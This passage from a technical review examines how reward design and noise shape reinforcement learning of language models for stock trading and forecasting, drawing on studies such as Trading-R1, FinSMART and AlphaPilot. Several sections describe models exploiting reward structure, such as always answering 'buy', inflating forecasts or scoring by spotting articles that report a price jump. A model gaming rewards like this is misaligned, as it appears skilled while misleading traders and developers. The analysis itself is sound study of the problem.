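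The return is a blend of seven horizons:

$$r_t = \sum_{h=1}^{7} \omega_h\left(\frac{p_{t+h+1}}{p_{t+1}} - 1\right), \qquad \omega_h = \frac{\eta^h}{\sum_{i=1}^{7}\eta^i}.$$

$p_t$ is the closing price on day $t$, and each return starts from the next day's close because the simulated trade happens then. The decay factor $\eta$ is below 1, so the one-day return always has the largest weight, even though the blend is meant to filter out brief fluctuations and emphasize the medium term.

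Deng and colleagues penalize opposing a strong trend (−1) more than failing to act on one (−0.75), which they say encourages awareness of risk, but the gap is small. Compared with holding, buying scores 1.75 more before a large rise and only 0.25 less before a large fall. If a large move is certain, "buy" therefore beats "hold" whenever the chance of a rise is more than one in eight. The reward of +1 for holding through a quiet period is what restrains trading.

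The reward also ignores what the portfolio already contains. In the backtest, "hold" means keeping the current position and "sell" means selling any shares owned, without going short. If the portfolio already contains the stock, holding it through a strong rise makes money, yet the model gets −0.75 for answering "hold".

Deng and colleagues trained on data from September 2022 to March 2024 and tested on the first half of 2025. The table gives annualized returns for their larger, 7-billion-parameter model, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

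| Stock | Buy and hold | AlphaQuanter |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −14.5% (−0.35) | −2.5% (0.05) |
| Meta | 45.6% (1.25) | 41.9% (0.78) |
| Microsoft | 36.8% (1.41) | 47.2% (1.17) |
| Nvidia | 25.5% (0.74) | 45.4% (0.66) |
| Tesla | −28.9% (−0.20) | 42.7% (0.58) |
| Average | 12.9% (0.57) | 34.9% (0.65) |

Training clearly changed the model, because the same model with the same tools but no reinforcement learning averaged 4.5%. The evidence for an advantage over buying and holding is weaker, because about two-thirds of that advantage comes from Tesla, and buying and holding had the higher Sharpe ratio on three of the five stocks. Deng and colleagues also averaged the results over three-month windows, each starting a week after the last, and AlphaQuanter again did better, with 52.3% against 23.3%. But those windows overlap and cover the same six months, so they add little independent evidence.

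The results depend heavily on the cut-off for a large move. Raising it from 1.5% to 2% reduced the average return to 21.3% and the maximum drawdown from 24.9% to 9.2%, because the model held more often. Lowering it to 1% reduced the return to 20.2% and increased the drawdown to 32.7%. With a badly chosen cut-off, the model ended up always giving the same answer, such as "buy" or "hold". The algebra predicts this for a model with little directional knowledge, because its best answer depends mostly on how often a move counts as large.

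### What Trading-R1 pays for always buying

In Trading-R1's training data, 47% of each asset's days are labelled "buy" or "strong buy" and only 15% "sell" or "strong sell". Weighting Xiao and colleagues' reward table by the exact proportions gives the average reward for a model that gives the same answer every day regardless of its input. The second column gives the averages with the table's rows and columns swapped, because the paper's description of the penalties doesn't fully match the printed table.

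| Constant answer | Reward table as printed | Rows and columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| Buy | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Hold | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Sell | −0.92 | −0.86 |
| Strong sell | −1.33 | −1.31 |

With the printed table, a model with no predictive information maximizes its expected reward by always buying. With the swapped table, buying and holding give it almost the same reward. Under both tables, always selling scores far worse than always buying, even for a stock that fell throughout the period.

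Evidence can overcome this preference. With the printed table, "sell" has a higher expected reward than "buy" once the two sell labels have a combined probability of about 38%, if the probabilities of the other labels shrink in proportion. The bias therefore comes mostly from how rare the sell labels are, and less from the penalties. Xiao and colleagues attribute what they call a "structural long bias" to training on large companies in a rising market, but their label proportions would produce one in any market. In a rising market the bias also earns money, so it is easy to mistake for skill.

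### Forecasting the size of a move

Guo and colleagues reward a numerical forecast. If $p$ is the forecast and $y$ the realized return, the score is zero when the signs differ and otherwise

$$s(p,y) = \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}.$$

A forecast of +3% for a stock that gains 5% scores 0.75, and a forecast of +0.5% scores 0.18. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and multiply by 100 when reporting results.)

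The stock that rises or falls 5% has an expected return of 0.5%, but a forecast of +0.5% scores only 0.10 on average, because it scores 0.18 when the stock rises, which happens 55% of the time, and 0 when it falls. A forecast of +5% averages 0.55, and even a forecast of −5%, in the less likely direction, averages 0.45. The score therefore rewards forecasts far larger than the expected return. For normally distributed returns with a mean close to zero, the highest-scoring forecast is about three-quarters of the standard deviation, in the more likely direction. If a stock's return has a standard deviation of 8%, the highest-scoring forecast is about 6%, even when the expected return is 0.1%.

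A good estimate of the mean return is small relative to the actual move; in the example, the exact expected return is 0.1 times the size of the move. Guo and colleagues nevertheless list small forecasts as a weakness of existing models, whose typical forecast was 0.14 to 0.44 times the size of the actual move. Training raised the ratio to 0.79 for the smaller model and 0.86 for the larger one, and better agreement on size accounted for 85% and 79% of their respective gains in score.

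Some of that gain requires no knowledge of individual stocks. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's trained forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, the forecasts still scored 28.3, compared with 24.0 for the untrained model's unshuffled forecasts. Under the normal distribution above, a forecaster who knew each stock's volatility but guessed the direction at random would score about 33, or somewhat less on real returns because they include more extreme moves. That is still close to the 35.2 that the larger trained model scored on the unscreened candidates.

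There is still a good case for the score. An investor may want to know whether a stock is likely to move by 1% or by 10%, and can't learn this from a model that forecasts a fraction of a percent for every stock. The score is also bounded, so a few extreme moves can't dominate training. The smaller model also learned something about which stocks would move a lot, as the rank correlation between the sizes of its forecasts and of the actual moves rose from 0.06 to 0.31. Multiplying the untrained forecasts by the best constant for each horizon raised their score only to 34.2, compared with 47.0 for the trained model.

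Treating the forecast as an expected return can lead a trader to take far too large a position. The log-wealth rule sets the position at roughly the expected return divided by the variance, which for the example stock is 0.005/0.0025 = 2 times the trader's capital. Using the highest-scoring forecast of 5% instead gives 20 times the trader's capital, and a 5% fall would then wipe out the trader.

A developer could avoid this by having the model give two numbers: an expected return, scored by squared error, and a typical size of move, scored by absolute error. But squared error gives the model very little to learn from. For the example stock, the squared error averages 24.75 squared percentage points for the correct forecast of 0.5% and 25 for a forecast of zero, so knowing the expected return exactly improves the score by only 1%.

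## Weak signal and noisy updates

For the example stock that rises or falls 5%, forecasting the exact expected return gives an average squared error only 1% lower than forecasting zero. This proportional reduction is called R-squared (R²). Good monthly forecasts of real stocks have an R² below 0.5%.

### How much of a return is predictable

A return can be written as $r = s + e$, where $s$ is the part that someone could have forecast from information available on the decision date and $e$ is everything else. If the standard deviations of the two parts are $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$, the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sigma_s/\sigma_e$, and a perfect forecast of $s$ has

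$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{IC} = \sqrt{R^2}.$$

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecasts and the returns that followed. An IC of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 1%, and at that level the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is also about 1%. RankIC is the same correlation computed on ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme returns.

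An imperfect forecast can have a positive IC and a negative R², as when a model ranks stocks well but makes every forecast ten times too large. The score that Guo and colleagues used encourages such forecasts because it favours numbers far larger than the expected return.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) tested how well machine learning predicts the monthly returns of individual stocks, using more than 900 predictors. According to Mirova's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, an ordinary linear model with all the predictors did worse on new data than no model. Restricting the linear model raised the R² to about 0.26%, and decision trees and neural networks reached 0.33% to 0.40%. An R² of 0.40% corresponds to an IC of about 0.06.

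An R² this small can still be useful to investors. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) forecast S&P 500 returns from variables such as the dividend yield and the Treasury bill rate, and compared the squared errors with those of a forecast that repeated the historical average return. Only two of the four valuation ratios and two of the five interest-rate variables beat the average. Results improved when they ruled out forecasts that made no economic sense, such as a negative expected return for holding stocks. The predictive power was still small, but they found it could substantially improve a portfolio.

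Suppose the market has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and an investor can forecast its monthly returns with an R² of 0.5%. Under the log-wealth rule from the previous section, adjusting the position each month to match the forecast raises the Sharpe ratio to about 0.56. The average return rises proportionally more, by about a quarter, because the investor also takes more risk.

The signal is small partly because traders compete for it. When they have information that reliably predicts a rise, they buy, which raises the price until there is little left to predict. *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, from the investment firm AQR, contrasts this with recognizing cats in photographs, which people do correctly almost every time, no matter how many others have learned to do it. Chicago Booth's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* describes a theoretical analysis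 with a similar conclusion, in which very profitable opportunities are rare and even the most powerful learning methods struggle with the noise in past returns.

Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz point out in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (2020) that flexible models can capture complicated patterns but may also fit the noise in old data and so perform poorly on new data. This is a particular problem for language models with billions of weights, which are among the most flexible models.

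### How many outcomes a small edge needs

Suppose a policy makes one trade a day, with an average return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 2%. It would earn about 13% a year before costs, which is a good result. After $n$ independent trades, the standard error of the average return is $2\%/\sqrt{n}$. For an average of 0.05% to be two standard errors above zero, $n$ must be 6,400, which takes about 25 years of trading.

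The same calculation works for other signal strengths. The table assumes that the predictable part is always the same size and that the noise is normally distributed.

| Information coefficient | R² | Direction right | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16% | 67% | 21 |
| 0.06 | 0.36% | 52.4% | 1,100 |
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 51.2% | 4,400 |
| 0.025 | 0.06% | 51.0% | 6,400 |

Trading many stocks at once speeds this up, but less than proportionally, because their returns are correlated. If a policy buys 100 stocks a day and each pair of returns has a correlation of 0.2, their average return is as noisy as the average of about five independent trades. Collecting the equivalent of 6,400 independent outcomes then takes over five years. Subtracting the index return from each stock's return removes most of the shared movement. If that reduces the correlation to 0.01, the 100 trades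 count as about 50 independent ones, and half a year is enough. This is a strong reason to use excess returns in the reward.

Extra versions of the same input add no new outcomes, so Trading-R1's roughly 100,000 training examples cover at most about 5,000 outcomes, fewer than the 6,400 needed here.

A working-paper version of Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* shows that a variable that genuinely predicts returns is still quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period.

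### One price move for the whole group

GRPO samples several rollouts on the same input, but taking more of them does not average out the noise in market returns. More rollouts do help in mathematics, where the correct answer is fixed and additional attempts give a better estimate of which kinds of reasoning lead to it.

With a market reward, every rollout on one stock and date faces the same realized return $R$. If rollout $i$ takes position $a_i$ and earns $a_i R$, the update from that date, before any division by the standard deviation, is

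$$g = R \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(a_i-\bar a)\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i),$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(o_i)$ is the change in the weights that makes the text of rollout $i$ more probable. The return is a common factor outside the sum. Sampling more rollouts gives a more accurate estimate of how to make the model buy more often. Whether training then applies that change or its opposite depends on the sign of $R$, about which further rollouts provide no information.

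A developer with a budget of 8,000 rollouts should spread them over many dates, because eight rollouts on each of 1,000 dates provide 1,000 market outcomes to learn from, while 80 on each of 100 dates provide only 100.

As the previous section showed, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the direction of $R$, not its size. Suppose five of eight rollouts buy, three sell, and the stock falls 1%. In percent, the rewards are −1 for each buy and +1 for each sell, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so the advantages are −0.78 and +1.29. A fall of only 0.01% gives the same advantages. Trading costs don't change this, because they are the same for buying and selling, so subtracting the mean removes them.

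Ignoring the size of a move does only moderate harm. If returns are normally distributed, learning from direction alone takes about 1.6 times as many outcomes as learning from the full return, so the 6,400 outcomes become roughly 10,000. Real returns include more extreme moves than a normal distribution, and ignoring size then helps by keeping a few extreme days from dominating training.

When the reward has other components, small price moves also make the update more sensitive to noise in those components. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's update for one prompt, and the bound doubles when the variance of the rewards within the group halves. On a day when buying and selling earn almost the same, a slight inconsistency in a formatting score can decide which rollouts have a positive advantage. More rollouts do reduce this kind of noise, because it differs from one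 rollout to the next.

### From a 51% edge to certainty

Consider a model that can only buy or sell and earns +1 for the right direction and −1 for the wrong one. It buys with probability $p$, and buying is right with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $(2q-1)(2p-1)$. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of buying, the quantity that training adjusts, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 2(2q-1)\,p(1-p).$$

This is positive whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5, so on average every update makes buying more likely until the model always buys. The factor $2q-1$ is 0.8 when $q$ is 90% and 0.02 when $q$ is 51%, so the model reaches certainty 40 times faster with the stronger edge, but it ends up always buying in both cases. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the $p(1-p)$ term but not this conclusion.

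Always buying is the right decision in both cases if the aim is profit on a fixed position. But the model's probability of buying no longer indicates how strong the evidence is, so a trader can't use it to decide how much to invest.

With a weak edge, the model may also become certain of the wrong answer. Suppose rollout groups are large and the learning rate lets one date move the probability of buying from 50% to 56%. If buying is right on 51% of dates, a model that starts at 50% will reach a 1% probability of buying before it reaches 99% about a quarter of the time. Nearly all its rollouts then agree, so further dates rarely provide a signal to correct it. Steps one-fifth as large reduce the risk to about 0.1%, but training then needs roughly 10,000 dates.

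GRPO's penalty for diverging from a reference model can stop this drift. In the same simple model, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a reference that buys half the time, and a 51% edge, the policy settles at about a 60% probability of buying. If the edge is above about 53%, the policy still ends up always buying.

### GRPO and overconfident forecasts

Under GRPO, the problem may persist even if the model is asked for a probability and scored with a formula that favours honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, half the rollouts forecast 70% and half forecast 90%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 90% forecasts earn 0.25 more than the 70% forecasts if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't. On average they earn 0.15 less, so the honest forecast has the higher expected reward.

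Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap exactly 2 in both cases. The average difference becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, so training favours the 90% forecast. This happens because the division removes the large penalty for a confident mistake, which had discouraged overconfident forecasts.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first with a minimal model that chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each of 20 kinds of question. Under standard GRPO, this model learned to forecast 1% for every kind with a true probability below one-half and 99% for every kind above. They then trained a language model with 4 billion weights to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average under standard GRPO, and by 4 points or less under PPO, GRPO without the division,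 and a related method that also skips it. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Clipping the updates made no difference.

Other researchers have seen the same effect in forecasts of world events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% after training without the division. But the model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for this.

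*AlphaBet* provides the most direct later test, comparing pairs of models that differed only in whether the division was used in training, under two scoring formulas. With the division, forecasts became too extreme and the probabilities got progressively worse under both formulas, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Rewarding the reaction on the day of the news

FinSMART keeps the division, and Iacovides and colleagues argue that comparing answers within a group suits noisy rewards. But the eight answers to one article are all scored against the same day's return, so comparing them can't remove the noise in that return. Their choice of return strengthens the signal far more than the comparison does.

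The untrained model rated the sentiment of each article, and the ratings were compared with the stock's excess return. For articles from The Motley Fool, an investment website, the correlation was 0.41 on the day of publication and 0.03 on the next day. The average gap in excess return between stocks with positive and negative articles fell from 5.0% to 0.3%. For MarketWatch, a financial news site, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.03. By the earlier table, detecting the same-day correlation takes about 20 independent outcomes, while detecting the next-day correlation takes over 4,000.

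The researchers therefore trained on same-day returns and tested on next-day returns. They kept only articles that clearly concerned one company and for which the untrained model gave a usable sentiment. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 30,000 articles published through 2018 took eight hours on one graphics processor. The test used about 325,000 articles from January 2019 to June 2021. Each day's portfolio was long the companies with the most positive news and short those with the most negative, with all positions opened at the next morning's opening price and closed a day later.

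| Method | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | RankIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 69.3% | 1.09 | – |
| FinLlama | 87.9% | 0.98 | 0.048 |
| FinDPO | 109.8% | 1.12 | 0.053 |
| FinSMART | 264.9% | 1.97 | 0.061 |

FinDPO is the most useful comparison because it starts from the same Llama model but learns from human labels. The cumulative returns are sums of daily returns, without compounding.

Iacovides and colleagues report no trading costs, which matter because the portfolio changes daily. Replacing every position each day takes four trades per dollar of long position, two to open and close the long side and two for the short side. At that rate, a cost of roughly 0.1% per trade would wipe out FinSMART's entire return over about 630 trading days. The true break-even cost is higher because not every company would be replaced every day, but a trader would also pay to borrow the shorted stocks.

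RankIC is a better guide than cumulative return to what the model learned. FinSMART's RankIC was 15% higher than FinDPO's, while its cumulative return was 141% higher. A few large price moves may explain much of this difference. FinSMART's return and Sharpe ratio imply annual volatility of about 46%, nearly twice that of the index, even though its long and short positions should cancel most market-wide movements.

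Training on same-day returns mainly teaches the model to recognize how the market reacts to news. Many articles appear after the price has moved, and some report the move, so the model may also learn to earn the reward just by noticing that the text describes a jump in the share price. It can predict the next day's returns only to the extent that prices keep moving in the same direction. If the market overreacts to a kind of news and then corrects itself, the same-day reward trains the model to make the wrong trade.

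The next-day RankIC of 0.061 suggests that some of the learning carries over. But the comparison doesn't include the untrained Llama model or a copy trained on next-day returns. FinSMART also trained on articles from the same two publications as the test set, which may account for part of its lead over FinDPO.

### Scoring many stocks at once

Besides discarding unpredictable examples, a developer can raise the signal by making each reward depend on more outcomes. In *AlphaPilot*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write formulas that rank all the stocks in a Chinese index, for example by how much each fell over the last five days. Over several turns, the model uses a tool to test its formulas on past data and revises its selection based on the results. A fixed procedure then combines the selected formulas into one ranking. The reward is based on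 the average of that ranking's IC and RankIC over a later period that the model never sees.

With 300 independent stocks, the daily IC of a worthless ranking would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging over 21 days reduces this to about 0.013, so a true IC of 0.04 would be about three standard errors above zero. A single trade provides almost no evidence by comparison, although the actual improvement over a single trade is smaller than these figures suggest because stocks in the same industry move together. The rollouts for one date still share one future, but it now consists of thousands of daily stock returns, and a rise in the whole market doesn't affect the ranking.

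The test ran from July 2025 to March 2026 and charged 0.1% for trading. All the portfolios held long positions only.

| Method | CSI 300 return | CSI 300 RankIC | CSI 500 return | CSI 500 RankIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPilot | 42.9% | 0.060 | 54.2% | 0.062 |
| Same model, untrained | 0.6% | −0.013 | −4.8% | 0.009 |
| Starting formulas with linear regression | 34.5% | 0.036 | 18.6% | 0.019 |
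| AlphaGen | 25.2% | 0.011 | 48.9% | 0.004 |

Holding all the stocks in equal amounts would have earned about 21% and 36%. AlphaPilot beat those returns by about 21 and 18 percentage points, which is still a good result for nine months.

Nine months of profit on the CSI 500 barely distinguished the best ranking in the test, AlphaPilot's, from a nearly worthless one. The worthless ranking came from AlphaGen, an earlier system that searches for formulas without a language model. It was almost unrelated to the next day's returns, yet AlphaGen earned nearly as much as AlphaPilot, with nearly the same Sharpe ratio (2.82 against 2.86). In a separate comparison on the CSI 300, a version of AlphaPilot that selected formulas without regard to diversity or stability had the highest RankIC, 0.063, but earned only 34.4%, against 48.6% for the full version.

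### Using a market's own forecast as the target

For events such as elections, prediction markets offer another way to reduce the noise. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Rewarding the model for predictions close to the market price gives it a more stable target than the eventual outcome, which is always 0 or 1.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how random outcomes affect training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a probability and randomly set the target to 100 or 0, so a problem with the answer 30 had a target of 100 in 30% of cases. After 512 examples, the model gave the original answer about 75% of the time in the first version and about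 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for correct formatting did so about 67.5% of the time, so at this scale training on random targets worked slightly worse than training with no information about the answer.

Levy then used the prices of 512 Polymarket contracts as targets. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters moved much closer to the market's probabilities, and ended closer to them than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate attempt that used actual outcomes as targets, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation in the outcome experiments and says this weakens those results.

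Training on outcomes can work with more data and a better algorithm. Turtel and colleagues' untrained model had an average squared error of 0.215. Training it without the division, on the 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, reduced the error to 0.192, compared with 0.151 for the market. Training a model to match prices instead penalizes it for disagreeing with the market even when the market is wrong.

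Stock returns have no direct counterpart to this target. A share price is the market's valuation of a company, and no exchange quotes a stock's expected return over the next ten days. Option prices come closest. They reveal how large a move traders expect, so they would suit a model that forecasts the size of moves. But they contain little information about direction, because option pricing ties the average expected move to the interest rate regardless of what traders believe about the stock.

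### Search at different noise levels

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared easier and harder feedback within one trading system. Language models propose changes to the code of a Bitcoin trading program, a backtest scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This process depends on noisy scores much as reinforcement learning does, but the language models' weights stay fixed.

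The researchers applied the method to tasks ranging from execution (how to place orders once the program has a forecast) to forecasting. Changes to execution have large and immediate effects on profit, and the improvements held up on nine months of later data. Improvements in forecasting held up only partly, with some overfitting. The new forecasts increased profit on later data only after the researchers readjusted the trading rules to suit them. Improving both together gave the highest Sharpe ratio on later data, but also the largest drop in profit between the data used for selection and the later data.

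This suggests that market feedback works better for learning how to trade on a forecast than for learning to forecast. The evidence comes from one asset and one simulator, and any execution gain in simulation depends on how realistically the simulator models the effect of orders on prices.

### A control with shuffled returns

A model can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the information in its rewards. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

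Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. One explanation is that clipping updates strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped this Qwen model but had little effect on Llama or harmed it. It also notes that a mismatch in question format probably understated Qwen's starting accuracy, which would inflate any gain.

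Random rewards don't usually help. In one set of results from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), across twelve checkpoints, performance rose in 28 of 96 runs with random rewards and fell in 59. It rose in 22 of 24 runs with correct rewards.

This matters more in trading than in mathematics because real market rewards are close to random. A reward that favours the better direction 51% of the time is equivalent to one that is always right on 2 dates in 100 and random on the other 98. If a model improves after such training, the random part of the reward could have caused the improvement.

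A developer could check whether a model has learned to link news to returns by training a second copy with the returns shuffled, so that each input is scored with the return from a different date. Everything else would stay the same, including the demonstrations, the formatting rewards and the number of updates. The shuffled copy could still learn to write valid answers, say "neutral" less often, buy more often in a rising market, and forecast moves of a typical size, but it could not learn which news precedes which return. Only the difference between the two copies on later data would measure what the model learned from the link between news and returns.

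No trading study appears to have published such a control. Neither Iacovides and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues include one in their comparisons. Guo and colleagues came closest by shuffling their trained model's forecasts among tasks, which tests the forecasts but not the effect of the rewards.

One pair of training runs would not be enough for a trading study. Two of Levy's runs with random targets differed only in the simulated coin flips, yet one model ended near the result for correct answers and the other near the result for formatting alone. A trading study would need several runs of each kind, which multiplies the training compute but requires no new market data.

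## Delayed outcomes and credit for individual steps

Even a reward with plenty of signal is useful only if training can connect it to the decisions that produced it. Market returns make this hard. A ten-day forecast can't be scored for ten days, and by then other events have also moved the price. A model may run 17 searches before it forecasts, and the single score at the end doesn't show which of them helped. In a running portfolio, today's profit also depends on what the model bought last week.

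### Choosing a horizon

The wait for outcomes is rarely an obstacle when developers train on historical data, but it prevents them from using the newest data. With a horizon of 126 trading days, the longest that Guo and colleagues use, decisions from the last six months have no reward yet.

The more important factor is how the horizon compares with the time the market takes to absorb the information behind a decision. The earlier policy's trades gain an average of 0.05% in a day, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the information keeps moving the price at that rate for ten days, the ten-day return averages 0.5%, with a standard deviation of about 6.3%, because the spread of the sum of independent daily moves grows with the square root of time. If the information moves the price only on the first day, the ten-day return has the same standard deviation but averages only 0.05%. The table shows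 how many independent decisions it takes for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero.

| Information moves the price for | One-day reward | Ten-day reward |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| Ten days | 6,400 | 640 |

In this example, a horizon ten times too long does as much harm as one ten times too short. The news articles in FinSMART resemble the first row, since their correlation with excess returns almost disappeared after a day. Slowly growing orders at the pump maker might resemble the second.

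Trading costs are a reason to use longer horizons. The pump trade costs 0.3%, which is more than this policy's average gain over one day but less than its average gain over ten days of continued movement.

*Towards Smarter Trading*, a master's thesis by Li (2026), uses a horizon of five trading days as a compromise. This gives a trade time to reach the prices at which the model planned to take a profit or cut a loss, but limits how many unrelated events can affect the score. Guo and colleagues instead make the horizon part of the question, so one model learns all eight horizons. On their 0–100 score, the trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 49.3 for horizons of up to ten days and 43.7 for longer ones. GLM-5.3, a general model without this training, scored 48.9 on the shorter horizons and 57.4 on the longer ones, so longer horizons aren't always harder.

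### Overlapping periods

A model that decides every day can start a new ten-day period before the previous one ends. A year of 250 trading days then gives about 240 completed rewards, but they cover only about 24 non-overlapping periods. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) derives the correlation between overlapping windows, which is $(W-h)/W$ for two windows of $W$ days that start $h$ days apart, if daily returns are independent. Ten-day rewards that start one day apart therefore have a correlation of 0.9, even if the returns were unpredictable.

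If a policy holds the same position all year, the average of its 240 rewards is as noisy as the average of 24 separate ones. Changing positions reduces the noise, because a single price jump then raises some rewards and lowers others. If the correlation between a policy's decisions shrinks by a constant factor with each extra day between them, and consecutive decisions have a correlation of 0.9, the 240 rewards count as about 33 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 90, and with uncorrelated decisions they count as 240.

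The inputs matter in the same way during training. A model that is given a company's latest accounts and the past week's news gets almost the same text on Tuesday as on Monday. Training on both days therefore pushes the weights in nearly the same direction for nearly the same reason, and that reason may be luck.

Overlap can also distort an estimate. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found a higher small-sample bias with overlapping periods than with separate ones, despite the larger number of observations. If the test starts the day after the last training decision, that decision's reward includes test-period prices, so the gap between the last training decision and the test should be at least as long as the reward horizon. Guo and colleagues left 16 months between their last training reward and their first test decision.

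Holding many stocks adds outcomes, up to a limit. If each pair of $N$ stocks has a correlation of $\rho$, one period counts as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes, which is never more than $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, 24 periods therefore provide fewer than 120 outcomes, however many stocks the policy holds. Excess returns with a correlation of 0.01 do much better, at about 1,200 outcomes for 100 stocks and 2,000 for 500. However, these still come from only 24 stretches of market history. If one industry did well for most of that year, training will favour whatever reasoning led the model to buy it.

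### The Sharpe ratio as a daily reward

Trading costs already link the days of a running portfolio, and a risk-adjusted reward also links them. The Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, so a single day doesn't have one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) gives this as the reason to use a daily version.

The standard daily version dates from the 1990s. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), used it to train small numerical trading systems. It requires a running average of returns, $A_t$, and one of squared returns, $B_t$:

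$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1}).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly old returns fade. A common choice for daily data is 1/252, which gives a memory of roughly a year. The running Sharpe ratio is $S_t = A_t/\sqrt{B_t - A_t^2}$, leaving out the risk-free rate. The differential Sharpe ratio is the rate at which this changes as today's return begins to count, that is, the derivative with respect to $\eta$ at zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) gives the formula as

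$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac12 A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}.$$

It is easier to read after a substitution. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which today's return exceeds the running average, then

$$D_t = z_t - \tfrac12 S_{t-1}\,(z_t^2 - 1).$$

Suppose the running average is 0.1% a day and the standard deviation is 1%, so $S$ is 0.1. A 1% gain then gives a reward of +0.91, a 1% loss gives −1.11, and a flat day gives −0.05. On ordinary days like these, the first term dominates, and the reward is close to the day's return divided by recent volatility. A 10% gain gives 5.05, but a 20% gain gives only 0.15, less than a 1% gain, because the squared term nearly cancels the first.

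After a losing run, $S$ is negative, so the squared term increases the reward for large moves in either direction. A policy that is likely to keep losing money can raise its reward by making its returns more volatile. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses nearly the same formula but subtracts a penalty whenever the portfolio falls further below its previous peak, which discourages the added volatility.

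Moody and Saffell tested the reward on monthly data from 1970 to 1994. Each year they retrained linear models on the previous 20 years of 84 financial and economic series, and the models went long or short the S&P 500. With a trading cost of 0.5%, a majority vote of 30 such models had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for buying and holding. Much of the advantage came from avoiding a few large falls, such as those of 1974 and 1987, so it depends on fewer successes than the 300 months of testing might suggest.

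According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, Moody and Saffell later found in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001) that this reward gave steadier returns than training on profit. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) adds that systems trained on either reward beat one that traded on forecasts from a model trained to minimize squared error.

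The differential Sharpe ratio is an approximation, and a closer match to the exact Sharpe ratio isn't necessarily better on new data. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the two, using PPO for both. The exact version did significantly better in the training years, but its developers expect a consistent advantage only if the overfitting is solved.

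### FLAG-Trader

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FLAG-TRADER*, trained a language model on a similar reward. Every day the model reads a prompt with recent prices, its cash and shares, and its last ten actions and rewards. It then buys with all its cash, sells everything or does nothing. The reward is the change in the Sharpe ratio of all daily profits since the start:

$$r_t = SR_t - SR_{t-1}.$$

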